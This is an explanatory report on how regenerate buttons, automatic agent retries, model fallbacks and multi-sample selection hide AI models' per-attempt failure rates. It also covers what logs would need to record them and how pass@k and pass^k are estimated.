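# How Regenerate Buttons and Automatic Retries Hide the Failure Rates of AI Models

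## What counts as an attempt, a task and a failure

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer the same request well once and badly the next time. Most products built on these models have a way to try again. Chat windows have a "regenerate" button. Agents, which are models that work through a job step by step with tools such as a browser or a code editor, repeat the steps that went wrong. Other software asks the model several times and passes on one answer. These features are useful, but they make the model's failure rate hard to see. If a user presses the button twice and gets working code on the third try, the model has failed twice even though the user got what they wanted.

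A task is what the user wants done, however many tries it takes. An attempt is one sampled output of the model on that task, or one complete run of an agent. A retry is any further attempt at the same task, whether a user, an agent or the surrounding software starts it. The per-task failure rate is the share of tasks that end without a correct result after all the attempts the product allows. The per-attempt failure rate is the share of attempts that fail. It includes only first attempts here, unless the text gives another basis, because retries mostly happen after something has gone wrong and so over-represent difficult tasks. If a user gets working code only after a retry, that counts as a success in the per-task rate and a failure in the per-attempt rate.

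### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them, the token joins the text, and the calculation starts over. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has probability

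$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%, while raising it to 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%. Low temperature sharpens the distribution and high temperature flattens it, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* puts it. Services often also trim the list of candidates before drawing a token. Google Cloud describes keeping only the most probable tokens, filtering those again, and then choosing among the rest by temperature.

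Identical prompts often get different answers even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. That order depends on how many requests the server handles in a batch, which varies with how busy it is. When the researchers forced a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

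Differences that small can matter a lot in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in early tokens can make such a model produce a different chain of thought and change its accuracy.

Developers often can no longer lower a model's temperature setting to make its outputs less random. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons. Anthropic returns an error for any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and its migration guide says that even a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Testing one of these models once therefore gives a single sample from a distribution of possible outputs.

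This is also why a retry can help. For a given prompt, model and settings, each attempt has some probability of being correct. If it is 10%, the first attempt will probably fail, but the next has the same 10% chance of succeeding. If it is zero, because the task depends on a fact that is in neither the model nor the prompt, retrying won't help. (Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do.) A difference in wording is only weak evidence that two answers differ in correctness. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace put him in the same city, and a model can just as easily produce 80 phrasings of one mistake.

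### Where retries happen

The most familiar retries are the ones users start themselves. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of Amazon's design guide for web applications, gives a typical example. A user asks how to plan a software release schedule and gets a paragraph about "cascading milestone dependencies". The user clicks the refresh icon, and the model samples a new answer from the same prompt and conversation. The new answer replaces the old one, and the system deletes any messages that followed the old answer. Users can also stop an answer midway and regenerate it immediately. An answer that a user stops because it is useless also counts as a failed attempt, even though the model never finished it.

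Products differ in what they do with the rejected answer. In Copilot Chat, users can still look at earlier responses (GitHub, 2025). Under GitLab's *Manual Retry for Duo Chat Responses*, a specification for a coding assistant, users can reach earlier attempts with navigation arrows, but the model receives only the displayed attempt when the conversation continues. A ChatGPT subscriber complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, that the earlier answer now appeared to vanish from the page. Someone reading such a conversation later would think the model had answered only once.

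Agents retry with no user present. *Your Retry Logic Is Teaching the Agent the Wrong Lesson*, a 2026 post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes an agent that calls a tool with a malformed argument. The surrounding framework makes the agent try again, each time with a newly sampled call, and the third call happens to have the right form. The log shows a green checkmark, and no error counter increases. The post contrasts this with the fault that engineers invented automatic retries to handle, in which a valid request reaches an overloaded server. Resending that request involves no new model output, so under the definitions above it is not an attempt, and the failure belongs to the server.

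The agent's attempt and failure counts also depend on how broadly the task is defined. If the task is to produce a valid tool call, the agent made three attempts and failed at two. If the task is the whole job the user assigned, the agent is still on its first attempt, which may well succeed. Both counts are legitimate, but combining them in one rate is a mistake. It is easy to make because both kinds of event appear in the same log.

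In the remaining cases, software retries before anyone sees an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option for developers whose requests trip a safety classifier, a filter meant to block dangerous requests. The service reruns the blocked request on another Claude model within the same call. In the sample response, Claude Fable 5 declines the message "Hello, Claude" as a possible cyber threat, and Claude Opus 4.8 replies with a greeting, which the user receives. The developer gets a list of the attempts, with zero output tokens for the first, but the headline token count covers only the attempt that produced the reply. Refusing a dangerous request is the right result, but Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can also trigger the classifier, and in that case the refusal is a failed attempt.

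Evaluators can switch on the same option. Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, records which model served each answer, according to its documentation page *Fallbacks*. That record is worth keeping because a score obtained with fallbacks measures a combination of models.

Software can also generate many answers on purpose and submit one of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this a common way to make models and agents more accurate. It succeeds only if at least one candidate is correct and the selection procedure picks a correct one. Outsiders often can't tell how many candidates there were. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that performs "more model work" than the standard one and bills for the tokens used to produce the final answer. "More model work" could mean that the model writes several complete answers or one long one.

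### Regenerating and rewording

Regenerating means asking for a new answer to an unchanged prompt. Users also call it rerolling or swiping. Cloudscape distinguishes it from typing "try again" into the chat box. The button resubmits the original input exactly, while typing "try again" adds a new prompt, which the model processes together with its rejected answer. Both count as retries because the user still wants the same thing done.

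A regeneration is a second draw from the same distribution, so it helps estimate how often the model succeeds on that prompt. Rewording the prompt changes the distribution, and if the new prompt works once, we can't tell whether the model got lucky or the user supplied a detail the first prompt lacked. Similarly, an agent framework that silently samples another tool call is regenerating, while one that first gives the agent the error message has changed the prompt. The tianpan.co post recommends including the error message because it makes the next call a correction rather than a gamble.

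A count of clicks on "retry" can mix repeated draws with requests that differ in wording, model or source files. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, a help page for a university chat tool, describes a single icon under each response that offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". The last two are instructions, so they reword the request. GitHub's retry button lets users send the unchanged prompt to a different model, which has its own success rate. GitLab's specification has the assistant fetch the current version of any file the prompt refers to, so a retry may send the same words with different file contents.

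### Visible and hidden failures

The checker is whatever decides whether to accept an output or try again. It can be a person reading the answer, a suite of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or the agent itself.

Suppose a user asks for a function that computes invoice due dates. The first version crashes, so the user regenerates. The crash is a visible failure, a wrong output that the checker (here, the user) rejected. The second version runs, and the user pastes it into the billing system without noticing that it gets the end of February wrong in leap years. This is a hidden failure, a wrong output that the checker accepted as correct. An attempt can therefore be correct, visibly wrong, or wrong but accepted, and only a visible failure prompts another try.

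Checkers also reject some correct answers. Those attempts still count as correct, but they trigger unnecessary retries. Some users regenerate good answers because they are curious about an alternative, while others give up on bad answers without retrying. The retry rate, the share of outputs followed by a retry, is therefore a poor measure of the failure rate and can be too high or too low.

Whether a failure is detected depends heavily on who or what checks the outcome. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of checkers for agents that operate websites, ran different checkers over the same 99 failed outcomes and 36 successful ones. A program that a model had written in advance accepted 3.5% of the failed outcomes on average, while a model asked to judge each outcome directly accepted 31.7%, about nine times as many. But the program accepted only 77.8% of the successful outcomes, compared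 with 98.6% for the direct judge.

Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six out of eight AI judges. A second AI judge would usually miss such errors too. Hidden failures are by definition those that the product's own checks have missed, so counting them requires a more reliable standard, such as an expert's grading or a known solution.

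### An example product

The arithmetic in later sections uses an invented product whose users bring it 1,000 tasks. The model succeeds in 95% of attempts on the 800 easy tasks and 10% of attempts on the 200 hard ones.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Success per attempt | First attempts that succeed | First attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 95% | 760 | 40 |
| Hard | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
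| All | 1,000 | 78% | 780 | 220 |

The per-attempt failure rate is 22%, but no task in the product has a 78% chance of success. The hardest fifth of the tasks accounts for 180 of the 220 failures. Most people whose first attempt failed therefore have a hard task, and their second attempts will succeed far less than 78% of the time. Real workloads have more than two levels of difficulty, but it is realistic for failures to be concentrated in the hard tasks. One small model in Iyengar's data solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, but almost never solved 44 of them.

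The table does not divide the 220 failures into visible and hidden ones, because that depends on the checker. For illustration, at the two rates from *AgentProofBench*, the strict checker would let about 8 of the failures through and reject 212, while the lenient one would let through about 70 and reject 150. If we ignore correct answers that a checker wrongly rejects, the product with the worse checker would have fewer retries and so look better on a dashboard.

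If the example product reports only finished tasks, its success rate will be above 78%, and readers won't be able to tell how much of that rate depends on second and third tries. Users spend time and money on those tries. The missing number matters even more to someone who wants to use the same model where there is no second try, such as for sending emails that nobody reads first, because the relevant failure rate for that use is 22%.

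Retries may also favour hidden failures. A visible failure leads to another attempt, which may produce a correct answer, while a hidden failure ends the task because the checker has accepted a wrong answer. Retrying can therefore remove visible failures but not hidden ones, and each new attempt may produce either a correct answer or a wrong one that the checker accepts. Which of these happens more often depends on how often the model is correct on retried tasks and how often the checker accepts a wrong answer.

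## Finding the retries in a product's logs

To calculate either failure rate, evaluators have to know which outputs were attempts at the same task, and ordinary logs often don't show this. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) describes the problem in Adobe Express, a design app with an AI assistant. When a user asks for a birthday invitation, the assistant searches a library of templates, picks one and builds the design from it. The app logs the search and later logs the export of the finished invitation, but the two records share no field. If the invitation is bad, the log doesn't show whether the search found poor templates or the model spoiled a good one.

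Counting retries doesn't reliably show how often the search failed. A user may retry because the model made a mistake even though the search found good templates. The search may also fail without leading to a retry, because the model may make up for it with what it learned in training.

### What to record

Liang and colleagues propose four new fields: an identifier for each search, the full list of results before the model picks from it, the item that each later action used, and the identifier of the search that supplied that item. The same design works for retries if attempts take the place of searches. A log that supports both failure rates needs roughly these fields:

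| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task ID | One identifier shared by all attempts at the task |
| Attempt ID | One identifier per output, plus the ID of the attempt before it |
| Input | Exact prompt, earlier conversation, files, model version and settings |
| Output | Everything the model produced, including discarded and unfinished answers |
| Starter | User, agent or surrounding software |
| Reason | For example a button click, a typed complaint, a failed test or a refusal |
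| Use | Each copy, export or execution, with the ID of the attempt it came from |
| Grade | Correct or wrong, which a reviewer adds later |

The software creates a task ID when a user makes a new request. Each click on "regenerate" or automatic retry gets a new attempt ID under the same task ID. Typed follow-ups are harder to link, because the event alone doesn't show whether the user still wants the same thing. The software can link them provisionally, to be confirmed or removed in a later review. The links also have to work across sessions. When people leave Adobe's chat to export a design, the export is logged in a new session, and the old one looks abandoned.

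If a team can add only one thing to its logs, it should probably add the discarded outputs. Liang and colleagues rate the full list of search results as the most valuable of their four fields, and the case for keeping every model output is at least as strong, because running the prompt again produces a new sample and doesn't recover the old one. If software generates eight answers and saves only the one it shows, nobody can later find out how many of the other seven were wrong. A chat window can still replace the old answer on the screen, as long as the log keeps it.

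It is easy to record who or what started a retry, but the reason is often missing. Software that retries after an error can log the error. (Retried tool calls need their own identifiers, nested under the one for the agent's whole run.) A user who clicks "regenerate" doesn't give a reason. The product could ask a small random sample of these users why they clicked, with choices such as "the answer was wrong" and "I wanted another version".

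Here is how the log might look for a longer version of the invoice example, in which the user wants a function that computes due dates:

| Attempt | Starter and reason | Change in input | What the user did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User, new request | – | Ran it, saw it crash | Wrong |
| 2 | User, regenerate button | None | Stopped it midway | Wrong |
| 3 | User, typed message | Adds the error message | Ran it, saw it crash | Wrong |
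| 4 | User, model menu | Different model | Copied it into the billing system | Wrong in leap years |

The graded log shows three visible failures, one hidden failure and a failed task, but a dashboard that counts copied answers would show one success here.

The last column matters most. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that automated measures can miss a confident wrong answer that the user never checks, and they advise teams to report this as a known blind spot. The remedy is to grade a random sample of outputs, including ones users accepted. Their scheme is still a proposal, and Adobe had not added any of the four fields to its logs when they wrote.

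### Deciding what counts as a retry

A second message from a user may be an attempt to repair the answer or a request for something new, and counting the two together is misleading. At Adobe in August 2026, the reformulation rate was 44.4% in the assistant's chat and 33.1% in the gallery, where users search the templates themselves. Gallery users reformulate because the results weren't relevant. Liang and colleagues infer that chat users are mostly adjusting a design they can already see ("make it bluer"), because most chat prompts never trigger a search. If so, the higher rate in chat doesn't mean that chat works worse. But the team doesn't report grading the messages, so the real share of repairs is unknown.

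Evaluators can grade each output against the request as it stood when the model answered. If the user asked for a blue invitation and got a red one, the attempt failed and "make it blue" is a retry. The same message starts a new task if the user had never mentioned colour, because the first attempt met the request as written. The log can link the new task to the old one. When a request is too vague to judge, evaluators can mark the attempt as unclear and calculate the failure rate twice, counting unclear attempts first as failures and then as successes.

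Retries with reworded prompts count towards the per-task failure rate but don't belong in an estimate of how often the model succeeds on the original prompt. Separating them from plain regenerations requires the text of every prompt, and Adobe's log captured the text of only about 65% of the prompts users sent.

When a user switches to another model, the task stays the same, but each attempt counts toward the model that produced it. The second model's results will look bad because it mostly gets tasks that the first one failed. In the example product, suppose users notice all 220 failed first attempts and send those tasks to a second model exactly as good as the first. It would solve 38 of the 40 easy tasks and 18 of the 180 hard ones, a success rate of 25%, although the same model would score 78% on fresh tasks. A fair comparison of the two models uses their first attempts on the same mix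 of tasks.

Some users retry because they want variety. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, give the example of a shoe seller who asks for an eye-catching email subject, gets one, and then asks for ten others. They found that requests for more output were especially common when users were brainstorming catchy text such as product names and titles. People writing scripts or inventing characters often asked for more because they were building a long text in stages. Neither kind of request means the earlier output was wrong. The log should keep both kinds of request, with "variety" or "continuation" as the reason, and the earlier output should be graded on its own merits.

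Abandoned tasks, where the user leaves without using the last answer or complaining about it, are ambiguous too. The user may have given up, but people can also leave because they got what they wanted, as *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes of search systems that write their own answers. Adobe's chat had an abandonment rate of 59.5%, which is too high by an unknown amount because some exports happen in other sessions. Liang and colleagues propose labeling cases with no evidence of use and no sign of failure "unobserved outcome" and counting them as neither successes nor failures.

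Grading a sample can then narrow the uncertainty. Suppose 150 of the example product's 1,000 tasks end this way. The per-task failure rate can move by 15 percentage points depending on how an evaluator counts them. If a reviewer grades a random 50 of them and finds 20 without a correct result, the best estimate is that 60 of the 150 failed, give or take about 20. The unobserved tasks then add about 6 points to the failure rate, give or take about 2.

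A team should publish the rules it chooses along with the figures. At Adobe, the share of chat use that led to a "meaningful action" was 7.6% or 40.5%, depending on which actions counted as meaningful. Readers also need to know whether the log recorded each link between attempts or an analyst inferred it from timing.

### How often users retry

No large AI laboratory appears to publish the share of its chatbot's answers that users regenerate. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines the "retry rate" of the companion app Chai as the share of responses that users regenerate at least once. This report instead defines it as the share of outputs that led to a retry. If a user rejects two drafts and keeps the third, the retry rate is one out of one by Chai's definition and two out of three by this report's.

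The best evidence on what people do after an unsatisfactory answer comes from the messages they type. Mysore and colleagues studied 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users who agreed to share their logs in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. They had GPT-4o sort each follow-up message by type. The common types, such as restating or elaborating on the request, asking a question about the answer, and asking for more output, appeared in 18–30% of sessions. Explicit praise, complaints and polite thanks appeared in only 1–5%. A team that relies on thumbs-down buttons or written complaints will probably miss most of its product's visible failures.

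These are follow-up messages, not clicks on a regenerate button, so their frequency can't be used as a regenerate rate. The percentages also describe only sessions that had a follow-up. Mysore and colleagues started with 20.5 million Copilot sessions, kept the 2.8 million that were in English and had at least two user messages, and then selected the ones about writing. The figures would be much lower as a share of all sessions.

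Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, come closer to measuring regeneration. They also used GPT-4o, on user messages from WildChat's multi-turn conversations:

| Type of user message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another try, with feedback or clarification | 26.51% |
| Another try, same prompt with nothing added | 4.77% |
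| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

Repeating a prompt with nothing added, the closest typed equivalent of pressing "regenerate", accounts for about 6.5% of the messages that follow an initial request. People who wanted another try gave feedback more than five times as often as they repeated the prompt unchanged, so counting only exact repeats would miss most retries. The boundaries between the types are loose, though. "New request" includes prompts that substantially reformulate the original, and some of those are surely retries. The type for retries with feedback also includes refinements of answers that may have been fine.

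Jin and colleagues also found that after the fifth turn, 83.15% of user messages were further tries with feedback. A few long, frustrating conversations can therefore make up a large share of all retries, which is a good reason to count tasks as well as messages.

Some products depend on rerolling much more than these figures suggest. On Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, a "swipe" replaces the character's last reply with a new one. In March 2026 the company announced on its Discord server that it would cap swipes for free users in the coming weeks (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Paying subscribers would be exempt, and free users could spend the app's Charms currency to continue past the cap. The company said the limits would help it manage infrastructure costs. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* separately reports tighter limits for free users but does not mention swipes.

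The details from users are less certain. A week after the announcement, one user posted a screenshot of a notice that they had used up their daily swipes. Others said the cap applied across all chats, not to each character separately, and many repeated a figure of ten swipes, which the company had not confirmed. It is also unclear whether the caps still apply. In a September post, *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), the company promised unlimited messages on every plan but did not mention swipes. It filed for bankruptcy in October, and in December it announced a buyer that will keep the platform running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

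A company has little reason to limit a feature to save money unless people use it heavily, so the caps are decent evidence that rerolling was common on Character.AI. They don't show how common, and many swipes in a role-play may be for variety. Caps also reduce the number of retries in the log once free users run out of swipes, even if the replies are no better. Anyone comparing retry rates over time or between subscription plans needs to know what limits applied.

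### What public chat data leaves out

Outside researchers usually have to work with public collections of conversations, which leave out much of what happened on the screen. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticises WildChat and similar datasets for passing every model through one generic text box, without the features that shape how people use a commercial product. Its own dataset of 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude keeps some of those features, such as source links and visible reasoning. But its listed fields don't include discarded or regenerated answers, so a reader can't tell whether a shared answer was the model's first. Message times are available only for ChatGPT and Grok.

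Yan and colleagues collected links to conversations that users had chosen to make public. They argue that this avoids the self-consciousness of people who know researchers are watching. But the sample probably favours conversations that were worth showing to someone, and is unlikely to include dull failures that users gave up on.

Donated histories may be a better source. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses ChatGPT data that 300 users exported and donated. The files identify each conversation and message and give the time, the model used and any ratings, which is much of what an analyst needs to link attempts. However, 300 volunteers are a small sample.

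WildChat's users also differ from most Bing Copilot users, which is a problem for Jin and colleagues' figures and some of Mysore and colleagues'. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 Copilot users and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, who were active on at least 26 days in six months. Even among WildChat users active on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for Copilot users with the same level of activity.

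Hicke and Tomlinson compared the overall mix of tasks using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For user intents, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's light users and 0.26 from its heavy users. For subject areas, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat is therefore closer to the heavy users but doesn't match either group.

The likely reason is that WildChat's data came from a free chat service on Hugging Face, a site used mainly by people who build AI software. Many of the conversations also seem to come from programs that sent large numbers of prompts built from the same template to translate text or pick out names. An analyst who searches for retries by matching similar prompts could mistake these for one user retrying a request. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so it can also count several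 people as one or one person as several.

It's hard to say which way this biases a retry count. Heavy Copilot users completed more of their tasks, which suggests fewer retries, but their tasks were also more complex, which could mean more retries. This is less of a problem for Mysore and colleagues, because the most common kinds of follow-up were similar in Copilot and WildChat. Jin and colleagues' 4.77% has no second source to compare it with. Both studies also used conversations with models from 2023 and 2024, and people may retry less, or for different reasons, now that models are much better.

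Even with good data, it is hard to tell from a conversation whether the task succeeded. Hicke and Tomlinson used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to label conversations as complete or incomplete. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with each other on only 62% of it, and the model agreed with one of them on 52% and the other on 39%. Many of the WildChat conversations it called incomplete had no real task, such as one where the user only typed "Hi". Yan and colleagues had better results when they broke each conversation into separate user intentions. Their reviewers found that a model had identified 85.1% of the intentions correctly and had judged 92.5% of those correctly. But Yan and colleagues were checking whether the chatbot had addressed each request, and a wrong answer can still fully address a request.

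A company with its own logs can avoid most of these problems, but heavy users may still dominate its totals. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, while light and heavy users differed from the start. Retry habits may be just as stable, so an average over all messages could mostly reflect a few people who retry often. Evaluators can check this by calculating the retry rate separately for light and heavy users.

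## Converting per-attempt rates into per-task rates

After grading a model's attempts, evaluators know its success rate per attempt, but they often also want to know how many users would end up with a correct result if the product allowed, say, three attempts. They can calculate this from the per-attempt data, but only if they do so separately for tasks of different difficulty. If they put the example product's average success rate into the usual formula, they will expect about 11 of its 1,000 tasks to remain unsolved after three attempts, when the correct number is 146.

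### One task, several attempts

Suppose the model succeeds on a task with probability $p$ each time, whatever happened on the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two attempts both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is

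$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

With a single attempt, both measures equal $p$. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. On one of the example product's hard tasks, where $p$ is 10%, pass@3 is $1-0.9^3$, or 27.1%, and pass^3 is 0.1%. On an easy task, where $p$ is 95%, pass@3 is 99.99% and pass^3 is 85.7%.

If the checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, the per-task failure rate after up to $k$ attempts is 1 − pass@k. This rate is relevant to a programmer who can test each answer and regenerate until one passes. pass^k matters more to a company whose agent handles the same request from many customers, because one customer's success doesn't help the customer whose attempt failed.

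Both formulas require the attempts to be independent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this excludes any method in which later attempts use earlier ones, such as repairing code after seeing an error message. Plain regenerations meet the requirement, but retries with feedback or a reworded prompt don't. For those, evaluators have to run the whole procedure, including any feedback, and count the tasks that end with a correct result.

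### Where the two measures come from

Evaluators took up pass@k after *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Chen and colleagues credit the measure to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. They tested Codex on HumanEval, their benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a function gives the right output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when it wrote 100 samples per problem and only one had to pass.

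For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one of the 100 is right. A published pass@1 and pass@100 can therefore come from different temperature settings, in which case no formula converts one into the other.

The other measure, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy while using tools that read and change a database. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. Each task has one correct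 outcome, so software can grade an attempt by comparing the final database with the expected one and checking that the agent gave the customer the required information.

GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues repeated each task with the same customer instructions, so the results differed only because the agent and the simulated customer worded their messages differently each time. Current agents are much better than GPT-4o, but an average success rate can still hide this kind of inconsistency.

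### Estimating both from repeated runs

In practice $p$ is unknown, so an evaluator runs the model $n$ times on a task and counts $c$ successes. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ gives a biased estimate of the per-task rate.

Suppose 3 of 10 runs succeed and the evaluator wants pass@3. Using 30% as the value of $p$ gives $1-0.7^3$, or 65.7%. The better method is to consider every possible set of three runs. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from ten, and 35 of those sets contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%. Only one of the 120 sets contains three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.8%, where $0.3^3$ would have given 2.7%. In general,

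$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$. Chen and colleagues gave the first formula and Yao and colleagues the second. Both are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions. The reason is simple. Any $k$ of the runs are themselves $k$ independent attempts, so each set has exactly a $(1-p)^k$ chance of containing only failures, and the share of such sets has the same expected value.

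Chen and colleagues found that the $c/n$ method consistently underestimates pass@k, even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. The underestimate shrinks as $n$ grows, so a laboratory could raise its model's score just by running more attempts. The method overestimates pass^k, so more attempts would lower that score.

The unbiased formulas require at least $k$ runs per task, so three runs can't give an estimate of pass@10. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs for values of $k$ up to 100. The evaluator also has to fix the number of runs in advance, which rules out most product logs, because users stop when they get an answer they like. Suppose $p$ is 50% for a task, and each user stops after one success or three attempts. If an analyst divides successes by attempts for each user and averages the results, the estimate of $p$ will be about 67%.

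The same problem can affect research data. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that one of their two datasets came from researchers who sampled until the first success or a limit of 10,000 attempts. They suggest a different statistical model for such data. A company can avoid this problem by sampling real tasks from its log and running each a fixed number of times.

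### Why the average success rate gives the wrong answer

The example product succeeds in 78% of first attempts. Putting 78% into the two formulas gives

$$1-0.22^3 = 98.9\% \quad\text{for pass@3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.78^3 = 47.5\% \quad\text{for pass}^{\wedge}3$$

Both are wrong, the first because most tasks that fail on the first attempt are hard. The count below assumes that users notice every failure and regenerate up to twice.

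| Attempt | Easy tasks tried | Hard tasks tried | Easy solved | Hard solved | Success rate | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 200 | 760 | 20 | 78% | 220 |
| Second | 40 | 180 | 38 | 18 | 25% | 164 |
| Third | 2 | 162 | 1.9 | 16.2 | 11% | 145.9 |

The success rate falls from 78% on the first attempt to 11% on the third because almost all the easy tasks have already been solved, not because the model has become worse. After three attempts, 854 tasks are solved, and nearly all of the other 146 are hard.

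The formulas give the same result if the evaluator applies them to each group and then takes the weighted average. For pass@3:

- Easy tasks: $1-0.05^3 = 0.9999$
- Hard tasks: $1-0.9^3 = 0.271$
- All tasks: $0.8 \times 0.9999 + 0.2 \times 0.271 = 0.854$

And for pass^3:

- Easy tasks: $0.95^3 = 0.857$
- Hard tasks: $0.1^3 = 0.001$
- All tasks: $0.8 \times 0.857 + 0.2 \times 0.001 = 0.686$

So the true figures are 85.4% and 68.6%. Using the average success rate overstated how well the product recovers from failure and understated how consistent it is from one attempt to the next. The errors always go in these directions when tasks differ in difficulty and there are two or more attempts. Both $(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$ curve upwards as functions of $p$, so their average values across tasks are greater than their values at the average $p$ (Jensen's inequality). Calculating from the average $p$ therefore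 understates both the share of tasks on which every attempt fails and the share on which every attempt succeeds.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had a success rate of 61%. If every task had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or 2%. The measured figure was about 25%, because the agent succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

Evaluators can avoid this mistake by applying the unbiased estimators to each task separately and averaging the results, as Chen et al. and Yao et al. do. This doesn't require sorting the tasks into groups.

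### A formula for a continuous range of difficulty

A common way to describe a continuous range of difficulty is the beta distribution, a family of curves over the values of $p$ from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ means many tasks on which the model almost never succeeds, and a small $\beta$ means many on which it almost always does. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes difficulty this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues derive the resulting pass@k:

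$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The product on the right is easier to calculate by hand. Swapping the roles of success and failure gives the other measure:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

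The simplest case is $\alpha=\beta=1$, where every level of difficulty is equally common. Then pass@k is $k/(k+1)$ and pass^k is $1/(k+1)$, so at least one of three attempts succeeds on 75% of tasks and all three succeed on 25%. If every task had the average success rate of 50%, these figures would be 87.5% and 12.5%.

A beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.378$ and $\beta = 0.107$ has the same mean and spread as the example product's success rates. It gives a pass@3 of about 86% and a pass^3 of about 69%, both within a percentage point of the true values. Its pass@k becomes less accurate with more attempts. At 50 attempts it gives about 95%, but the product has solved 99.9% of its tasks. This is because the beta distribution includes tasks with almost no chance of success, while even the product's hardest tasks have a 10% chance of success on each attempt.

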